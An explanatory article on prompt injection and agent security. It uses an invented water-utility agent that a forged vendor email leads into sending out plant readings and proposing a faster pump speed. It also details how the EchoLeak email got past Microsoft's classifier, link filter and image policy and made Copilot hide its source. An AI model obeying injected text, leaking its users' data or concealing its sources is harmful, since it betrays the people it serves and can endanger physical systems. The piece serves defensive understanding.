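# Why AI agents break the assumptions of machine-learning security in connected office and industrial systems

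## Agents, industrial networks and what machine-learning security assumed

Machine-learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. Spam filters were among its first targets, in the early 2000s. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. For most of its history, the field dealt with models that receive an input, such as a photograph, and return an output, such as the name of an object.

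An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or creating a work order. Companies connect agents to email, document stores and other companies' services. In a water utility or a factory, some of those office systems exchange data with the networks that run the machinery, so an office agent may be only one or two connections away from a pump. Security methods developed for stand-alone models rely on assumptions that hold only partly, or not at all, for such an agent.

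### Attacks on a model

The field's usual taxonomy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which sort or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Attackers range from "white-box", who know everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, to "black-box", who can do little more than send queries and look at the answers. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and gives them their own index, with comments open until 18 December.

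Evasion is the best-studied attack. The attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, often in a way a person would not notice. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers on road signs and with printed glasses frames that mislead face recognition.

In an invented example, a model monitors a pump through two scaled readings, vibration *v* and temperature *t*, and raises an alarm when the score 3*v* + 2*t* − 4 is above zero. A failing pump with *v* = 1.0 and *t* = 0.6 scores 0.2, so the alarm sounds. An attacker who can shift each reading by at most 0.1 can lower them to 0.9 and 0.5, which brings the score to −0.3, and the alarm does not sound. This is the largest drop possible within the limit, 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so the alarm withstands this attacker only for pumps whose original score is above 0.5.

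The standard robustness objective turns that reasoning into a goal for training:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

*x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the model and θ is its parameters. δ is the attacker's change, and ε is its maximum size. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner part finds the most harmful change the bound allows, and the outer part looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss after that change. A common choice of loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)) for a pump that really is failing. With this loss, the example scores 0.60 before the attack, which ordinary training tries to reduce, and 0.85 after it, which robust training tries to reduce.

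In practice engineers approximate this through adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the model their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among three classes of defence that have remained effective, along with randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer under random noise, and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. All three reduce accuracy or add computing time. Defences in general have a poor record. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another bypassed 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each.

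Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples, which corrupts the finished model. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote "spam" messages full of words from legitimate mail, and filters trained on them began to block legitimate mail. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning. In 2017 a group added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, after which the model put any image with the patch into the class the attackers had picked. In industrial plants, engineers often retrain the detectors that look for attacks on control systems, because normal readings drift as a plant ages. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can make the detector miss the real attack.

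In model extraction, an attacker tries to steal a company's hosted model by sending it many queries and reconstructing it from the answers. Later work cited by Vassilev and colleagues says exact recovery is impossible, but an imitation with similar performance may be enough for the attacker. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who has the parameters can compute evasion attacks with white-box knowledge.

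### Six assumptions

All of this work shares a view of what a machine-learning system is and where its security problems come from. The six assumptions below are reconstructed from how researchers defined their problems and limited the scope of their field. Researchers never adopted them as a set of principles, and a few reflect a division of labour with other branches of security.

1. **The attacker enters through a known input or the training data.** In the pump example the ways in are two sensor readings and the records used for training. A defender can write them down. The research literature, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, deals predominantly with attacks at the training stage or the deployment stage of a model.

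2. **The system can tell the owner's instructions from outside data.** A spam filter takes its orders from its code and its training, and an email is only ever material for it to sort. A language model receives both as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this missing separation and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The equivalent for agents is indirect prompt injection: text placed in material an agent will read, so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

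3. **The model only produces output, and someone else acts on it.** A wrong label does no damage until a person or another program uses it. Self-driving cars strained this assumption early, since altered images have made them swerve into oncoming lanes. Even there, engineers had decided in advance what the car could do with the model's output. An agent's model picks the action.

4. **The tested system is the deployed system.** A robustness score describes one set of parameters under one set of conditions. If the owner later adds a tool or a data source, or if the system's memory fills up with new material, the score describes something that no longer exists.

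5. **Testers can judge the model apart from what surrounds it.** Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms around a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is a sensible way to divide the work as long as the hazards divide along the same line.

6. **Harm needs an attacker.** The same taxonomy sets aside design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. An agent can do damage with nobody attacking it. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's national cyber security centre wrote with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent with orders to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates in order to avoid restarts.

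Some of these assumptions were already failing before language-model agents came into use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from the people who talked to it. Users poisoned it, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which also updated itself continuously. Both systems soon differed from the versions that had been tested. A more general argument came in June 2026, when NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of a security model that relies on continuous monitoring and updating.

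Real attacks also cast doubt on the robustness objective's assumption that an attacker computes the most harmful change a fixed bound allows. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed the cases it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing a perturbation. The identity service ID.me logged more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks and some using other people's photographs. A limit of size ε on perturbations does not describe disguises like these. Malware researchers had the opposite problem, because methods built for images tend to produce altered programs that could not exist. The taxonomy itself also cites studies of real vulnerabilities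 that advise considering the full attack surface, including software, networks and storage, rather than judging the model on its own.

This history shows that the field could recognise the limits of its own simplifying assumptions, so agents should not be treated as wholly unexpected. But each earlier case strained only one or two assumptions in a system that otherwise fitted them, whereas an agent with a mailbox and a few credentials can strain all six at once. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same mismatch in the controls that organisations use today, most of which assume that AI systems are short-lived, narrow in scope or supervised by a person.

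### The parts of an agent

An agent is mostly ordinary software built around a language model. ASD's ACSC lists the other components as tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows.

The parts work together in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model a text containing the user's request, the owner's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to use, for example a mailbox search for "pump 3". The program, not the model, runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back so the model can select the next step. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. Most of the security problems arise because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the input the model uses to select its next step.

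*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides agents' tools into two kinds. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching the web or opening a file. Execution tools change something, as when they write a file, send an email or run a command. Some agents use one model for everything, while others have a planner that breaks the task into steps and a separate model that carries them out. An agent's memory may last for one session or persist across many.

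An agent reaches an outside system through a connector, which consists of a link and the credentials that make it work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these links. It lets developers avoid building a new connection for every pairing of agent and service, and makes it easy to add third-party tools. The credentials determine what the agent can do in the outside system, regardless of what its owner intended.

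Kim and colleagues point out that an attack on a simple chatbot can only run from the user's input to the model's output. In a system of several agents, attacks can also run through tools, memory and the environment, and between any of these and the model. Their survey rates agents on seven dimensions, including how trustworthy an agent's inputs are, how sensitive the data it can reach is, and who decides the order of its actions. More flexibility on any dimension generally means more exposure to attack. This reasoning is based on how agents are structured, so it does not show how often attacks succeed. The survey leaves out attacks on model internals, such as reconstructing training data, because they do not become fundamentally worse when the model sits inside an agent. Earlier security research on those attacks therefore still largely applies.

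### Offices, plants and the layers between them

Information technology (IT) means the office and business systems that handle data. Operational technology (OT) means the systems that monitor or control physical processes, including industrial control, building management, fire control and door access systems.

OT relies heavily on the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment according to fixed control logic. A PLC at a pumping station might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below one level and stop it when the water reaches another. It checks the water level many times a second, and none of this involves processing language. An operator can change the start and stop levels, which engineers call setpoints, without changing the logic. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many PLCs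 and lets operators send commands to them. Operators use it through a human-machine interface, usually a screen with a diagram of the plant. A database called a historian stores the readings over months and years.

Engineers commonly describe the whole arrangement with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site into stacked levels. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. The examples from a water utility are illustrations.

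| Level | What sits there | At a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Pressure sensors, valves, pump motors |
| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | The PLC at each pumping station |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA systems and operator screens | The operator's view of a station's pumps |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians | The database of plant readings |
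| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Email, documents, purchasing, work orders |

AI already appears at most of these levels. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, and predictive models at level 3 estimate when a machine will need repair. According to CISA, language models are typically found at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The levels describe how a site is organised but don't create barriers between its systems. The separation between levels 3 and 4 depends on what a utility's engineers have installed, which may be a strict one-way link or an old firewall with a long list of exceptions.

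In OT, "safety" means functional safety, which is the protection of people and property from physical harm by equipment, while "security" means the protection of information and information systems. A stolen customer list is a security failure that injures nobody, whereas a pump that runs against a closed valve until a pipe bursts is a functional safety failure, whether the cause was an intruder, a worn sensor or a tired operator. Safety engineers therefore never adopted the sixth assumption. They routinely plan for harm without an attacker, using devices such as a pressure switch that cuts power to the pump regardless of what the control system commands. They had less reason to plan for a program that reads a supplier's email and decides for itself how to respond.

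### The maintenance agent

The maintenance agent is an invented example. It works for the maintenance department of a water utility, on the business network at level 4. Its seven tools let it read the department's mailbox, search a document store, read a copy of the plant's sensor history, query a pump vendor's portal, create work orders, send email, and propose a pump setting to an operator.

Suppose a supervisor asks the agent why pump 3 at the river station is using more electricity than it did last month. The agent reads the sensor history and finds that the motor draws 8 percent more current for the same flow. It looks up the manual in the document store and sees a worn impeller (the rotating part that moves the water) listed as a likely cause. It searches the mailbox and finds a contractor's message about noise from the same pump. It also checks the vendor's portal, which shows the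 spare part in stock. The agent creates a work order for an inspection, emails the contractor to ask for a date, and proposes that the operator run the pump at 85 percent of its speed until someone has looked at it.

The model chose each step in that sequence after reading the result of the previous one, rather than following a script written in advance. This agent is at about level 3 on the five-level scale of autonomy that Lazer and colleagues use, which runs from 0 for a fixed response to 4 for continuous self-directed work. It plans and acts with little oversight, within a job that people have set for it.

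The first four tools retrieve information, and they differ in who can put text in front of the agent. Anyone with an email address can write to the mailbox. The document store holds the utility's own manuals, but also reports that contractors have uploaded. The vendor controls its portal, and the utility cannot inspect the vendor's security. The sensor history is mostly numbers. The agent reads a copy of it on the business network and has no connection to the historian itself. Even a retrieval tool can send information out, since each query to the portal reveals to the vendor what the utility is looking for.

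The remaining tools change something. A work order goes into the maintenance system, and a crew will act on it. An email may go to a colleague or to a stranger. The proposed pump setting appears as a message on the operator's desk, and the operator can ignore it or enter the new value by hand on the control screen. The agent holds no credentials for the SCADA system or for any PLC, so nothing it writes reaches a pump directly. Its output can still reach a pump indirectly if an operator accepts a setting or a crew carries out a work order, and these people have reason to believe what the agent tells them.

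## How an email or document comes to direct an agent

An outsider can exploit the trust that crews and operators place in the maintenance agent just by writing something the agent will read, without breaking into the utility's network or stealing a password. Kim and colleagues classify anyone who plants an indirect prompt injection as an external adversary, who cannot interact with the agent and can only alter material it may retrieve. They call this the most constrained kind of attacker, and also a highly realistic one.

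### One sequence of text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chat window shows separate messages from different speakers, but the model receives them as a single token sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library for running models, explains that the software joins the messages and inserts special marker tokens to show where each speaker's part begins or ends. The markers are a formatting convention, and two models trained from the same base model can use different ones. If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

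Tools lengthen the same sequence. As Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains, the surrounding program appends both the model's request and the tool's result to it. Suppose the supervisor asks the maintenance agent what is outstanding on pump 3. After two searches, the sequence contains the following, in this order:

| Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions about the agent's job and limits | The utility's developers |
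| Names and descriptions of the seven tools | The developers, or a tool's supplier |
| The question about pump 3 | The supervisor |
| A request to search the mailbox | The model |
| Three emails | A colleague, a contractor, and someone writing as the pump vendor |
| A request to search the document store | The model |
| A service report | The contractor who uploaded it |

The model computes its next token from the whole sequence. Developers intend the markers to indicate each part's level of authority, so that the model treats a tool result as information, never as a command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level, and the company instructs its models to prioritize instructions accordingly. The model has to learn that ranking, because nothing in the sequence enforces it.

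*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well models' internal activity reflects the role markers. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including user and tool result, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Since the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool-result markers, as happens when an agent retrieves a web page that contains a command. Across four models, the classifier still gave the text a 76 to 88 percent probability of being a user's, and at most 20 percent of being a tool result. The models' internal activity reflected the role suggested by the style of the text, and the markers made little difference.

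The models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The classifier also measures internal activity rather than behaviour, though the two appear to be connected. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the commands that registered least as user text to 70 percent for those that registered most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect some confusion in any model built this way. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal representation of a passage and has to guess whether the passage came from a trusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

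P = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and outside text. It is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

In an invented example, 90 percent of trusted passages look like instructions and 10 percent look like plain information. Among outside passages, 20 percent look like instructions and 80 percent look like plain information. The distance between the two distributions is 0.7, so the best guesser is wrong about a passage's source 15 percent of the time. But an attacker can make all the outside text look like instructions, which reduces the distance to 0.1 and raises the error to 45 percent, little better than tossing a coin.

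The same paper shows how this confusion can affect an agent's actions. At each position in the sequence, a model's attention mechanism adds up weighted contributions from other positions. Trusted and outside text go into the same sum, and the model's decision to call a tool depends on it. Delimiters don't prevent this because they are also text, and an attacker can imitate them. A passage's position doesn't prevent it either, because it doesn't identify who wrote the passage.

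The proof rests partly on an assumption. The overlap is certain for single words, because a word starts with the same representation whoever typed it. Deeper in the model, representations depend on the surrounding words, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap, citing published attacks as support. The formula also doesn't give the size of the error in any real product. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee for models of this type but leaves open how rare failures could become with better training.

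Two other papers reach the same conclusion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that attackers can always forge a boundary learned from content, because they work in the same content. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and warnings useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

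### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers faced a similar-looking problem in the 1990s. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, the program might paste the typed text directly into the database command. A visitor can then type characters that end the name early and start a new command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it, and the database interprets the command before the typed text fills the blank. The database then compares whatever the visitor typed with stored names and never runs it as a command.

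David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that it is dangerous to compare the two attacks, as NIST's taxonomy does. A database processes commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, marking the data sections, and scanning for attacks all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. The practical worry is that security teams who remember SQL injection will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and that suppliers will market products as one.

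Pant and colleagues prefer another precedent, the buffer overflow. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which for decades let attackers supply data that the machine ran as code. Containing the problem took roughly thirty years of layered measures, including hardware that blocks the execution of memory reserved for data and programming languages that prevent the error altogether. Pant and colleagues think language models need a similar change of architecture. David C uses buffer overflows to make the opposite point, that engineers could separate data from instructions in that case because the two did differ underneath. They disagree about what someone might build in future, but neither thinks a current model can separate data from instructions internally.

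The maintenance agent also has to understand its mail to be useful, whereas a database can store a customer's name without interpreting it. If a contractor writes that pump 3 is noisy and asks to visit on Tuesday, a good agent offers to arrange the visit. A filter that deleted every request from incoming mail would remove much of the reason for having the agent read it. The utility wants the agent to act on some outsiders' requests and not others, depending on who is asking, what they want, and what the supervisor intended.

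Even a perfect separation would leave one route open. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection separately from prompt injection. In malicious data injection, the attacker plants a false value rather than an instruction. If the vendor's portal gave the wrong maximum speed for pump 3, the agent could propose that speed to the operator while doing exactly what the supervisor had asked.

### The confused deputy

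A confused deputy is a program with high authority that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. It argues that when a model has tools, a manipulated prompt can cause wrong actions and not only wrong text, and that broad or long-lived permissions make the result worse. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only limit what a confused model can do. The worst case to plan for is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

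Suppose the utility receives an email in the pump vendor's name that looks like a routine service notice for pump 3. It asks the recipient to book an urgent inspection, send the last month's readings to a support address, and run the pump faster in the meantime. Before anyone at the utility opens the email, the supervisor asks the agent what is outstanding on pump 3. The agent reads the notice and treats it as part of the job.

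| What the agent does | Whose words led to it | Whose authority it uses | What an ordinary log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the mailbox | The supervisor's | The agent's mailbox account | A search for "pump 3" |
| Reads a month of sensor history | The sender's | The agent's read access | A routine query |
| Emails the readings to the support address | The sender's | The department's mail account | A message from the department |
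| Creates a work order | The sender's | The agent's account in the maintenance system | A work order raised during the supervisor's session |
| Proposes a higher pump speed | The sender's | None over the pump; the operator decides | A proposal from the maintenance agent |

The sender could not have read the sensor history or created a work order from outside, but the agent could do both with valid credentials, and every action it took was permitted. The log accurately records which account took each action. An investigator would also want to know whose words prompted it, which the log does not show.

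ASD's ACSC describes the same problem in a procurement department. An attacker compromises a minor tool that feeds a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

Better logging would help the utility somewhat. David C suggests that organisations consider recording the model's full input and output along with every tool call, and that they look into failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works. A full record would show that the vendor's notice was in the model's input before the readings went out. But the input also included the supervisor's question, two other emails and a contractor's report, so the investigator would still have to infer which of these influenced the agent.

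David C also cites a simple design rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the maintenance agent had opened the vendor's notice, it could do only what the vendor could do, so it could not fetch the sensor history. But the rule would also restrict the agent when it opened the contractor's honest email about Tuesday, and someone else would have to create the work order.

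### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in an office product concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract this material by sending a single email. The researchers reported the flaw privately to Microsoft and named it EchoLeak (official number CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analysed the case from public sources without repeating the attack.

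The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and could send the email from any address. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the victim never opened it or clicked on anything. The researchers had made retrieval likely by writing an email that touched on many everyday office subjects. The attack then exposed everything in the sequence Copilot was working from: the conversation so far, the documents and messages it had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

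The email got past several safeguards. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email was phrased as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. Copilot's answer could therefore include an image whose web address contained the stolen data, and the user's software tried to load the image automatically. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request, and the data went out through that service. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email got Copilot not to cite it, so the user saw at most what looked like a broken image.

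Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 that required no action from customers. The company published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs went public. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the relevant link and image formats from incoming outside content, and reported options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. The format changes closed the routes by which data left, and the restriction keeps some outside text away from the model, but neither gives the model a way to identify the source of its instructions.

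No theft is known to have taken place. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and a June 2025 CISA assessment in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record lists no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but that is too strong, because researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of a data theft technique already familiar from a dozen products. Ravia, whose company sells protection against such attacks, claims novelty more narrowly, saying that earlier demonstrations either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or tightly limited what an attacker could take.

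Copilot could also do less than the maintenance agent, which has a tool for sending email. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack needed an image to carry the data out.

### Where the trust boundary went

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while NIST scored it at 7.5 in its vulnerability database. Both judged that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. They disagreed on whether the attacker could alter data, and on whether the flaw in one component affected resources under a different security authority, which the scoring system calls a change of scope. Microsoft recorded a change of scope and NIST did not.

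Companies traditionally check traffic at the network edge, where a firewall decides what may enter, and users at the login, where they prove who they are. Email is supposed to pass the network edge, and the login correctly confirms the supervisor's identity. Only employees could use Copilot, and that restriction held throughout the EchoLeak attack because the outsider never tried to log in. Even when both checks work perfectly, they don't establish who wrote a particular paragraph of a retrieved message.

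Outside text now meets inside authority when the program adds a search result to the sequence. Ravia calls the resulting failure an "LLM scope violation": instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. The boundary between outside text and inside authority moves from one task to the next, so an engineer cannot mark it permanently on a network diagram. If the utility's own manual can answer the supervisor's question, no outsider's text need enter the sequence. If the next question sends the agent to the mailbox, anyone with an email address may have contributed text. When the agent queries the vendor's portal, the utility also depends on the vendor not having been breached.

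The route by which data leaves an agent is no easier to identify than the route by which instructions enter. In EchoLeak, the browser policy treated Microsoft's own domains as safe destinations, which is reasonable if those domains don't forward data elsewhere. But the Teams service did forward requests, so data sent to an approved address could reach an unapproved one.

### What remains of assumptions 1 to 3

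The assumption that an attacker enters through a known input or the training data only partly holds. The utility can still list the channels that bring text to its agent: the four reading tools, the tool descriptions, and anything the agent keeps in memory. But it cannot list who writes that text. The attacker's changes also have no fixed limit like the one in the pump-alarm example, because an email can contain any wording.

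The assumption that the system can tell the owner's instructions from outside data fails inside the model. It still holds for the program around the model, which can identify a passage as coming from the mailbox because it fetched it from there. This information is lost when the program joins the texts together, but a defence outside the model can preserve it as labels.

The assumption that the model only produces output, and someone else acts on it, is still literally correct. The maintenance agent's model writes a request and a program carries it out. Copilot wrote an answer, and the user's software loaded the image. But these programs act on any request in the right format, without the judgement that used to come between output and action. The consequences can be physical. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Nassi and colleagues in which an emailed invitation let attackers turn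 on a boiler. At the water utility, an operator still reviews the agent's proposed pump settings, so the old assumption holds for that one tool, provided that the operator has grounds to refuse a bad setting. The proposal carries the maintenance agent's name, though, and does not mention the vendor's email.

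## The view that the model can be made resistant

If the maintenance agent's model had reported the notice sent in the vendor's name to the supervisor instead of acting on it, no readings would have left the utility and no proposal would have reached the operator. Model developers try to produce that behaviour through training and classifiers that screen what the model reads and what it is about to do. Xu and colleagues, who focused on research from 2022 to 2025, rate model-centred defences as well established and work on the risks of interactions between agents as largely exploratory.

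One argument for making the model itself resistant is that any resistance it has learned carries over to each new system it is connected to. A utility that connects a model to its mailbox this year and to a vendor's portal next year doesn't have to write a new policy for each connector. A policy would also have to define in advance which outsiders' requests are acceptable, whereas a capable model can judge each request in context.

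Developers can also fix a weakness once for every customer, including a small utility with no security staff. Xu and colleagues add that attacks seen in the field provide data for further training, so a widely used model should improve faster. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than its benchmark scores (quoted in Willison, 2026).

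### Training and screening

For the pump alarm, adversarial training meant shifting two sensor readings by up to 0.1 and teaching the alarm the right answer. For an agent, developers plant instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results, and train the model to carry on with the user's task. The goal has the same form as before:

min over θ of E [ max over *a* in *A* of L( f(x ⊕ a; θ), y ) ]

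Here *x* is a task together with the material the agent reads for it, *a* is text an attacker adds, and x ⊕ a is the task with that text in place. The action *y* is what a faithful agent would do next. The set *A* contains every text the attacker could plant and replaces the numerical limit ε.

Nobody can compute the most damaging email the way an engineer can compute the most damaging shift of two sensor readings, so developers have to search for attacks. They employ red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, or they have another model write an attack, observe the result and try again. Training on the attacks they find protects against similar ones, but a longer search may find others.

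The training data also needs to include honest requests in tool results. A model that saw only malicious ones there would learn to ignore legitimate requests too, such as a contractor asking to visit on Tuesday.

Developers can also train a model to rank the sources of its instructions, as in OpenAI's chain of command. They write examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and reward the model for following the source with more authority. For example, the owner's standing instructions might forbid sending plant data outside, while the user asks for a summary of the mail and an email asks for last month's readings. The right response is to summarise the email, mention the request and send nothing. In principle this covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because a tool result, such as the email, has no authority however an attacker words it. But the model first has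 to recognise the text as a tool result, and in the models that Ye and colleagues tested, the style of a passage influenced this far more than its role markers did.

Classifiers add a check from outside the main model by screening the user's input, tool results, or the action the agent is about to take. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes that inspect tool results in many of the company's products and flag anything resembling an injected instruction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a setting called auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

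Screening produces false alarms. In a hypothetical example, an agent reads 10,000 emails and documents, ten of which contain an injection. A classifier that catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate texts will flag nine or ten attacks and about 100 legitimate texts, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The utility can make the classifier less sensitive so that it flags fewer legitimate texts, but it will then miss more attacks.

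### What attackers have achieved

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden answers out of a model. The original tests of most of these defences found success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search as well as human red-teamers, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Years earlier, adapted attacks had similarly defeated defences for image classifiers.

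A public competition in 2025 tested agents instead of separate defences. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Only about 3 percent of the attempts, more than 60,000, made an agent break its policy, for instance by giving unauthorised access to data or making an illicit payment. But when the organisers turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of their policies within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more resistant, which counts against the hope that models will automatically become resistant as they improve.

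Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, that focused on indirect prompt injection. Attackers had to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies took part in the research. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Each person made almost 600 attempts on average, far more than a casual attacker would make.

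Models released since then have done considerably better. Developers publish most of their results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report these figures from the 2026 cards:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
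| GPT-5.5 | Connectors; known attacks only | 3.7% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Browser, 129 environments; attacker adapts | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding; attacker adapts; 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test; 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

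These rates are best compared within a single test, because the tests differ in setting, number of attempts and strength of attacker. On Gray Swan's test, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09 percent, five times that of Fable 5. The largest drop came on the benchmark built from the 2025 competition. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's results, gives a single-attempt rate of about 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which stayed near zero after 100 attempts.

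The most recent cards continue the trend. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, released in September 2026 and followed by Fable 5.2 in November, on coding, tool use, control of a computer screen, and browsing. Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every evaluation. It was also Anthropic's most robust model to date on a benchmark of 37 scenarios that Gray Swan based on attacks from its competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

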